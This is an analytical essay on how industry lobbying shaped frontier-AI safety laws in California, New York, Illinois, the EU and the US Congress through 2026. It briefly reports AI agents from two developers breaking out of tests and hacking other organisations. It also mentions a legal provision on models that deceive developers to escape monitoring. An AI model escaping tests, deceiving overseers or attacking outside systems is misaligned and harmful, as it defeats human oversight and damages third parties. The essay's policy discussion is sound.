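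Most of these cuts follow from the veto and the experts' emphasis on openness. But SB 53 itself started out stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had approved a version by 10 votes to none that included independent audits from 2030. By September legislators had narrowed it in 13 ways, and the committee's own analysis gives the reason as "to address opposition concerns". Apart from ending the audits, the changes included these:

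- The revenue threshold for the heaviest duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to adjust which developers the law covers, and a state department will instead advise the legislature each year.
- Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they actually caused harm.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
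- Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from models they use internally, and instead send confidential summaries to the state.

This is the best evidence from any of the three states that opposition weakened a law, because legislative staff recorded the reason at the time. Expert advice can't explain the most important changes. The committee pointed out that audits fitted the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation. The experts had also called thresholds based on a company's size "generally undesirable", since a small company can build a risky model, but legislators raised the threshold. Better drafting doesn't explain the loss of protection for contractors either. Companies often hire contractors to attack a model and find its weaknesses, and they may be the first to learn that a safety plan is false.

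The analysis doesn't identify which opponent asked for which cut. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations criticised the revenue test for exempting small developers, so they are unlikely to have asked for a higher threshold. They also wanted 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty and an end to the special whistleblower rules, but got neither. Newsom's office may have wanted some of the changes, since a second veto would have left California with no law.

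The number of organisations on each side didn't decide the matter. The committee listed 56 names in support, three of which were versions of Encode's name, and nine organisations that opposed the bill or wanted it amended. Supporters had a strong reason to accept the cuts, because they wanted a law and their opponents would have accepted having none.

Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The bill met three of Anthropic's requests that legislators had refused in 2024, on incident deadlines, contractors and checks on cloud customers. It also let developers decide what went into their safety plans. Anthropic praised it for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the 2024 bill (Anthropic).

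SB 53 left out shared liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its 2024 proposal and which would have cost developers the most. In the August letter, Anthropic warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk little more than public disapproval. SB 53 fines large developers that break their own safety plans, but a weak plan is easy to keep. The final law was lighter than the one Anthropic had first lobbied for, but the company still endorsed it. It gave legislators two respectable reasons: no major law is perfect, and without this one, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure.

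### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original bill required developers to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The version they passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was still much stricter than SB 53. It banned the release of any frontier model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

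Governor Kathy Hochul had until December to sign or veto the bill. Shortly before the deadline, she proposed replacing its entire text with that of California's law, as Issie Lapowsky revealed in the AI news publication Transformer. Legislators did not accept this at first, but then negotiated some of their provisions back in. Hochul signed the original bill in December on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

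| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Incidents that only raise the risk of disaster | Reportable | Mostly not reportable | Mostly not reportable |
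| Models trained on a larger model's answers | Covered if computing cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The change to what counts as an incident could matter a great deal, for example if thieves steal a frontier model's weights but haven't yet used them. The June text would have required the developer to tell the state within 72 hours if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Under the final law, developers must report a theft only if it results in death or injury (New York State Senate, 2026). The one clear exception to requiring harm first is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic, a frontier developer, has since proposed a stricter rule than New York's, under which developers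 would report stolen weights within 15 days.

Replacing spending with revenue also gave New York's law the same gap as California's, since a well-funded laboratory with little revenue escapes the heaviest duties. The rule on models trained from other models' answers was meant to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that the governor's rewrite "let China off the hook", which is odd given how often the industry cites competition with China as an argument against regulation.

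Hochul explained the changes by writing in her signing memorandum that the June bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a fair criticism of the release ban, because a developer can't know in advance what risk a court will consider unreasonable, and there are few agreed tests for it. But a wish to match California better explains why the threshold changed from $100 million in computing costs to $500 million in revenue and the fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, since the old figures were as specific as the new ones.

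Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies and start-ups had been urging Hochul to make major changes to the bill and suggesting that it follow SB 53 more closely. According to Lapowsky, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. A super PAC was also attacking one of the bill's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. One person who had seen the governor's changes guessed that the super PAC had "scared her".

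Other evidence counts against lobbying as the explanation. Lapowsky's sources said Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry's lobbying group, had asked, and that the group had preferred some of the language in the RAISE Act. Bores had held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, so she received money from both sides. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. Hochul might also have preferred California's text simply because that state had already adopted it and companies were preparing to comply.

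The changes in the final law were almost exactly those the companies wanted, but the evidence that the companies caused them is weak, consisting mostly of timing and the guesses of anonymous sources. An itemised letter from a company, or a memorandum from the governor's staff explaining the lower fines, would make it much stronger. It is also unclear who got the audits removed earlier in the year.

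Lobbying may still have influenced New York indirectly. In September, California's legislators had adopted the $500 million threshold, the $1 million fine and the narrower definition of incidents to satisfy opponents there, and Hochul copied these provisions three months later. Even if no lobbyist ever spoke to her about them, companies benefited in New York from concessions that they or their allies had won in California.

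Legislators did get some concessions. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, while California allows 15 days. They must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" risks. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers, will carry out the law and have the power to demand further reports. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) quotes Senator Andrew Gounardes, the other sponsor, calling the result "the strongest law in the country", a claim that was defensible for about seven months.

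### Illinois adds audits

SB 315, which became law in Illinois in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The legislature then dropped a milder version from SB 53.

OpenAI had backed a very different bill in Illinois that spring, the disaster liability shield that Anthropic opposed. In 2024, Anthropic had proposed that courts examine a developer's safety plan after a catastrophe and count a bad plan against the developer. Under the Illinois bill, a developer that had published a plan would instead have escaped liability for ordinary carelessness. Taken literally, the bill would also have meant that such a developer could be liable for carelessly causing serious injuries to 99 people, but not to 100.

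There is a case for limiting liability, because a developer can't foresee everything that millions of users will do with a general-purpose model, and one ruinous lawsuit could make every company withhold useful products. A legislature could address this by capping damages or requiring insurance, and victims would still get some compensation. Under a complete shield, they would get nothing unless they could prove recklessness or intent.

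A stricter duty could pass in Illinois partly because the two best-known AI companies were fighting each other. Legislators who wanted regulation could point to a leading developer that wanted it too, which made the usual warning that rules would drive the industry away less convincing. By late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all supported some form of compulsory audit. They may have helped Illinois's law pass, or they may have accepted audits because they expected such laws.

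The audit requirement had also become easier to accept. SB 1047's auditors would have had to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe, a standard Anthropic feared was too ambiguous. Illinois's auditors have the simpler job of checking whether a developer does what it says. Since the largest developers already had to publish and follow a safety plan in California, the audit mostly adds an outside check. The audits start in 2028, which gives auditors time to learn how to do them.

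There seems to be no evidence that lobbying weakened SB 315. There is also little evidence that lobbying by Anthropic or by risk advocates produced its audit duty. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 listed requested amendments that match changes in that bill, but no public list seems to do the same for SB 315. Still, the law counts against the view that developers always get the lightest rules available.

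### Was a weaker law the price of any law?

Supporters of the compromises can argue that the alternative was no law at all, and that a weaker law is better than none. SB 1047 had strict duties, including a release ban, but it was vetoed. SB 53's duties are lighter, but since January 2026 developers have had to publish a plan and follow it. Hochul could have vetoed the RAISE Act too.

This argument justifies some concessions, but not necessarily all of them. In New York, people close to the talks described Hochul's offer as "take it or leave it", yet legislators refused it and won back the 72-hour deadline. In California, nobody outside the negotiations knows whether Newsom would have vetoed SB 53 over audits that weren't due to start until 2030. Wiener had already lost one bill, and to protect the next he may have conceded more than he needed to.

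Some advocates feared that light laws would prevent stricter ones. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that SB 53 was "always meant to be a floor" and that Hochul was turning it into a ceiling. Bores said after the negotiations that New York had proved SB 53 was "merely a first step". What happened in Illinois supports his view, since legislators there added audits within a year of California's decision to leave them out. But Lapowsky noted that some people have suggested SB 53 as the model for a national standard. If Congress adopted it and overrode stricter state laws, the cuts that California made for the bill's opponents in September 2025 would apply in Illinois as well.

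## Did lobbying change the EU's rules for the largest models?

The European Union adopted binding rules for the largest AI models in 2024, a year before California did. Lobbying almost certainly changed those rules. But two European start-ups seem to have influenced governments the most, and in the final text lawmakers rejected several requests from American companies.

### Builders or users?

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Act that regulated AI according to its use. It would ban a few uses and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and policing. This approach worked badly for general-purpose models, which have no single use. If a recruitment firm builds a screening tool on OpenAI's model, lawmakers have to decide which of the two companies must meet those duties.

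Developers wanted the duties to fall on the recruitment firm. The firm knows that it is ranking job applicants, while OpenAI may not, and a rule based on everything a model could be used for would make every general-purpose model high-risk. But the firm can't inspect OpenAI's training data, retrain the model, or control risks that arise during development.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each amend a Commission proposal. They then settle their differences in private talks with the Commission, known as trilogues. Lobbyists can therefore approach three institutions and 27 governments.

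### OpenAI's paper and the Parliament's text

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, obtained it through a freedom of information request. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote. It described its own safeguards and asked officials to do four things:

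1. Avoid treating general-purpose models as high-risk by default.
2. Delete an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work.
3. Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions.
4. Let developers make safety updates without a long official assessment first.

The text the Parliament approved in June 2023 met the first two requests. On the third, Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that a new exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

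As with Anthropic's letter in California, the requests were specific and came before the changes. But Google and Microsoft had made the same general argument, and some MEPs were already inclined to agree. In March 2023 the two MEPs leading the work proposed that systems like ChatGPT should count as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative, objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all". MEPs recorded 67 meetings with lobbyists about AI that month, the most in any month that year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The Parliament then dropped the idea. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, attributes this to the lobbying.

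The Parliament's text would still have regulated OpenAI. It set separate duties for developers of "foundation models", the Parliament's name for general-purpose models trained on broad data, and passed by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, check their training data, limit energy use and register each model (Article 28b, EUR-Lex). OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the new category.

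The duties in Article 28b would have applied to models of every size, including free ones. They would have bound a small laboratory as well as Google, so the article was not targeted regulation.

### Three governments change course

By autumn 2023 the trilogue negotiators were discussing stricter rules for the most capable models, including regular checks by independent auditors. Then France, Germany and Italy turned against any regulation of foundation models. At a Council meeting on 9 November, the Parliament's representatives reportedly gave up two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023).

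France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish data sheets giving their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. They would face no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology. Microsoft had made the same argument to the Commission in March.

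Two start-ups had been making the same case in Paris and Berlin. Mistral, founded that spring, had 22 employees. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department within about two months and dined with President Macron. Stanislas Polu of the start-up Dust, who was also at the dinner, wrote afterwards that he had seen the state "make an announcement based on that the next week". Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister. As minister, O had said "we need more regulation", but in 2023 he helped organise a letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would damage competitiveness.

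In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November. In its lobbying papers, the company argued that the law should regulate applications of AI but not the models themselves.

### What the companies asked for and what they got

The institutions reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. The table compares some of the companies' requests with the Act.

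| Request | Who made it | What the final Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Don't make general-purpose models high-risk by default | OpenAI | Agreed |
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Agreed |
| Regulate only the most capable models | Microsoft | Partly agreed: the heaviest duties apply only to them, but other developers have lighter ones |
| Exempt models that aren't on the market | Microsoft | Partly agreed: research is exempt, but developers must assess risks that stem from development |
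| Regulate models only when someone uses them for high-risk purposes | Google | Refused |
| Drop the separate tier for advanced models | Google | Refused |
| Drop disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Refused: developers must publish a summary of what they trained on |

Microsoft's success over independent experts mattered less than it appears to, because Article 28b had mentioned them only as one example of an appropriate method. A developer might have complied without using any. The loss of the outside audits that negotiators discussed in October mattered more. The final duty to evaluate models, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, does not mention auditors. Legislators in California and New York later gave up outside audits too.

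Corporate Europe Observatory called the deal a major victory for the developers of the most advanced systems, because it dropped most of the Parliament's binding duties, including checks on fundamental rights. That is a fair complaint for someone worried mainly about biased hiring software, but the result is more mixed for someone worried about catastrophic risk. The Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents, while the Parliament's broader Article 28b required neither.

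The compute threshold of 10^25 operations has also come to cover more models. In March 2024, only OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded it, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Training runs have since grown so much that even developers well behind the leaders can be covered. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new Act, which gives developers a reason to lobby the Commission.

### European champions or American lobbyists?

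Timing is the best argument that European industrial policy mattered more than American lobbying. American companies had been lobbying for more than a year and had more meetings in Brussels than anyone else, yet the Parliament voted for duties on every foundation model. The talks broke down only when France and Germany decided the duties threatened companies they hoped would become national champions. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, said that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe.

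The threshold supports the same conclusion. The rule at first applied only to GPT-4, so it suited Mistral and Aleph Alpha much better than it suited OpenAI. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later called the Act "perfectly manageable for us".

American companies still had some influence. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had asked for rules covering only the most capable models. American developers had also spent a year spreading the argument about applications that the three governments adopted. The European companies weren't entirely separate from American ones. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had invested in Mistral, and in February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million.

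The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether Mistral and Microsoft had been discussing that deal during the negotiations. People involved in the Act told him that the American companies had lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". That may be true, but Mistral had its own reason to oppose the rules, which would have applied to its only product.

Industrial policy therefore explains more than American lobbying does, but lobbying partly shaped that policy too. By the usual measures of money and staff, Mistral was one of the weakest companies involved. It had influence because Macron's government already wanted it to succeed, and it could tell that government which rules would get in the way. Mistral was helping an ally pursue a shared goal, which is close to what Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts. The duties in the Act are still binding and carry fines, so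 the three governments got much less than they had asked for.

### What the meetings register shows

Senior Commission officials publish their meetings with lobbyists. In *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI between January and the autumn of 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Google had ten. Corporate Europe Observatory later put industry's share for 2023 at 78%, without explaining why this was lower than the roughly 87% in its earlier count.

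MEPs also publish their meetings, which British MPs and members of the US Congress don't have to do. By 12 October 2023, MEPs had registered 277 meetings about AI, 185 of them with industry. Researchers found these by searching the subject lines for "AI" and similar phrases, so they will have missed meetings with vaguer titles such as "digital policy".

Like other registers, this one doesn't record what anyone said, but freedom of information requests reveal some of it. Corporate Europe Observatory used one to get papers from the Swedish government, including a 134-page document in which Meta set out the three institutions' positions in columns and added a fourth column for its own wording. Hall and Deardorff would call this a legislative subsidy, and few campaign groups could afford to produce such a document. But MEPs aren't subject to freedom of information requests, and the trilogues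 are secret.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell who had inside information. In early September 2023, Google asked for rules on "only the most capable foundation models". On 13 October, Microsoft sent governments a paper asking for rules on "only the most capable category". Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a top tier of models. Corporate Europe Observatory takes Microsoft's paper as proof that the company knew about the talks, but Google's earlier request shows that the idea was already in circulation.

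The register's biggest gap is lobbying of national governments. It omits the dinner with Macron and Aleph Alpha's meetings with German ministers. Anyone who relied on the Brussels records would conclude that Google and Microsoft mattered most, because they leave out much of the European start-ups' lobbying.

### The code of practice

The Act sets only broad requirements for developers of the largest models. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaigners. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts. Campaigners complained that this gave developers a better chance than anyone else to influence the code that would govern them, as the title of Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* suggests.

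Questioning developers separately makes sense because only they know which tests they can run. But the experts could have given critics equal time or published a record of the workshops.

The companies weren't satisfied either. In a confidential paper in early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object.

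The Commission published the final code in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show some other way that it meets them.

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that large technology companies had succeeded in weakening the code. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that they didn't get everything they wanted. The safety chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, although Microsoft had got references to independent experts removed from the Act itself. The large number of developers who signed doesn't settle whether lobbying weakened the code, because they may have found it weak or may already have been doing most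 of what it asks.

### Which rules did the EU delay?

In the same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral's, called for a two-year pause on the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused at first, but in November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The part on AI took effect in July 2026 and delayed only one of the two sets of duties.

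| Rules | Who has to comply | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | Developers | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| High-risk systems | Mainly companies that supply or use AI for purposes such as hiring | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules |

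Reports that the EU has "delayed the AI Act" are misleading about frontier AI. The Commission's current text of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are in the article that defines systemic risk.

*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compared the Commission's proposals with companies' lobbying positions and found a close match. The match shows that the companies got what they wanted, but not that their lobbying caused this. The Commission also had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. If lobbying did win the delay, it helped the many businesses that use AI more than the few that build the largest models.

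### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission couldn't punish developers for breaching their duties. This looks like the penalty-free start that France, Germany and Italy had wanted, although EU laws often take effect in stages. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

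The AI Office would rather hold private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers than use its enforcement powers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Talking first is sensible when the rules are new. But these talks will also influence what the rules mean in practice, and the companies' critics don't take part in them.

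The EU's rules for the largest models may soon face their first serious test. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their AI agents broke out of tests and hacked other organisations. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. If those lawyers are right, developers have much of the exemption for unreleased models that Microsoft asked for in 2023.

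## Why has the US Congress not regulated frontier AI?

Congress has passed no law that puts safety duties on frontier developers, although the EU and three American states have. The Republicans who led both chambers in 2025 and 2026 mostly didn't want one, and the members who did couldn't agree on whether it should replace the state laws. Lobbying explains that disagreement better than it explains the Republicans' opposition. In September 2026 OpenAI was urging Congress to pass mandatory rules, but members left to campaign without passing any.

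### What preemption would remove

Much of the industry wants preemption more than anything else from Congress. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called it "Big Tech's top policy priority" in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026). For frontier AI, preemption would mainly override the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Governor Newsom recently added to these laws by signing two more in California, one on independent assessment of new frontier models and one on a register of AI auditors (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

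The case for a single national standard is stronger for frontier AI than for most products. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for people who never voted for its legislators. The federal government also has the classified intelligence and weapons scientists needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a bomb.

The case against overriding state laws before passing national rules is partly about bargaining. A developer that dislikes state laws now needs Congress to override them, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate, so it has a reason to accept some federal duties in return. If Congress blocked state laws first and promised national rules later, the developer would already have what it wanted, and 41 senators could then block the national rules.

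Congress could avoid the problem by setting a floor, meaning minimum duties that states may add to. More than a dozen groups, including risk advocates, consumer organisations and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders for this on 16 September 2026. In a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they said Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". But a floor would do little for a company that objects to facing many different rules.

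The two sides are closer in principle than their campaigns suggest, and most of the fight is over what Congress would put in place of the state laws. Brad Carson runs Public First Action, a political group that has fought preemption. But he told CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach. Representative Ted Lieu described "bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing".

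### Why preemption lost 99 to 1

The first serious attempt to block state AI laws offered no federal rules in their place. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws aimed at AI. Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, but everything in such a bill has to affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, which states would have had to stop enforcing those laws to receive.

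Andreessen Horowitz joined OpenAI and Google in supporting the moratorium, while child safety groups and musicians joined Anthropic in opposing it. The opponents who mattered most were probably state officials. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it, and so did 17 Republican governors.

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so four of them could defeat the moratorium if every Democrat opposed it. Among the Republicans with doubts was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law in 2024 to stop AI from imitating musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for such laws and for child safety, but she withdrew her support a day later. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

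Supporters of preemption couldn't hold a majority together, but the 99 votes to remove the moratorium exaggerate how unpopular the idea was. Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost, and many of his colleagues would probably have accepted the five-year deal.

The industry's spending did not secure the moratorium for several reasons. The industry wanted to change existing policy, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that wealthy groups have a much harder time changing policy than defending it. The companies also disagreed with one another. A governor can tell a senator from the same party and state that a bill will cost the state money, and no Google lobbyist can say this with the same authority. Finally, the moratorium covered AI of every kind, so people with no interest in frontier models opposed it, and a narrower proposal might have kept Blackburn's support.

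### Trump's order and his framework

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025, looking for a way to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. President Trump then signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones, and officials to consider withholding broadband money from states that had them.

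Three of the steps were due by 11 March 2026, but *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reports that six weeks later the agencies had not completed or announced any of them. One was the list of onerous laws that the Justice Department needed for its lawsuits. White House staff had more immediate influence by calling legislators in Republican states to get AI bills changed, which Axios described as a "whack-a-mole approach". A state senator who wants the president's endorsement may take such a call more seriously than a lawsuit.

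On 20 March the White House sent Congress a four-page framework for a national law, which again called for preemption. Bloomberg Government asked lobbyists about it, and even the friendly ones were doubtful. Bruce Mehlman, whose clients include Andreessen Horowitz, praised the framework but pointed to "tiny margins, minimal trust, and imminent elections". Joel Richard, whose clients include Apple, said it didn't make a law that year any more likely, because Republicans disagreed among themselves about who should pay for harm caused by AI. These predictions turned out to be right, though lobbyists have an incentive to tell clients that a fight will be long.

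### The bargain offered by Obernolte and Trahan

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the most detailed attempt to trade federal regulation for limits on state laws. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required audits of the largest developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", a phrase quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

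This was far narrower than the 2025 moratorium. A state law on how landlords or employers use AI would probably have survived, though courts would have had to decide where development ends and use begins. The safety laws of California, New York and Illinois clearly concern development. If the freeze had started in January 2027, it would have lasted until January 2030, and Illinois's annual audits would have begun two years late. Federal audits twice a year would have been worth that delay if they had started on time and an agency had enforced them.

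Unions, consumer advocates and many House Democrats disagreed. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, even though Trahan is one of them. A safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In July the sponsors took the frontier rules out of the larger package and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act. The shorter bill left out many of the subjects that had attracted opponents, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). But it kept the three-year preemption, which remained unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats, according to *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026). Trahan told a rally in September that the bill should "just be the start". She also defended giving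 oversight to the Commerce Department rather than the security agencies, on the grounds that the public could see the work there.

### The rush of September 2026

In early September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke out. Members of both parties introduced bills or called for votes on their existing ones. The table lists the main bills and their status at the end of the month. The last column is a judgement based on leaders' public statements.

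| Proposal | What it would do | Where it stopped | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal, Senate | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Introduced in 2025; sponsors were asking leaders for a vote | Party leadership |
| Obernolte and Trahan, House | Require safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, and preempt state laws for three years | Introduced in July | Party leadership and the dispute over preemption |
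| Lieu and Moran, House | Require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Introduced in July | Party leadership |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune, Senate | Impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state laws | Still a private draft | Disagreement among the negotiators |
| Warner and Schatz, Senate | Create a safety board with access to models 45 days before release | Cruz objected on the Senate floor | Committee chair |
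| Sanders | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | No vote | Little support in either party's leadership |

Hawley and Blumenthal had the simplest request, because their bill had existed for a year. In a letter to congressional leaders, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to ensure it continued. A bill that turns existing practice into law should be among the easiest to pass, so its failure to reach a vote is better explained by the leadership than by its contents.

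Sanders's plan was at the other extreme. He arranged a closed briefing by Geoffrey Hinton and others for colleagues of both parties, but the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had already ruled out any moratorium on development because the United States would "lose our edge to China". The president and nearly every developer also opposed a ban, so lobbying was not needed to stop it.

### The Senate talks

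The talks between Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, were the most promising. Thune and Klobuchar had got an AI bill through committee in the previous Congress, and Thune decides what reaches the Senate floor. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models. Together these powers would have gone well beyond any state law and come closer to the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

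The senators soon disagreed about how far to go (Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wasn't part of the negotiations and opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks after an election when the old Congress still sits (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

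On the same day, Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his safety board bill by unanimous consent. This procedure skips the committee and the debate, but a single objection can block it, and Cruz objected. He said the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", and that a federal standard had to deal with the "patchwork of state laws" (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)). He also warned against legislating hastily. This was a fair point, since the bill was so new that it didn't yet have a number, but Cruz chaired the committee that could have examined it.

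### Lobbying, leadership or lack of time?

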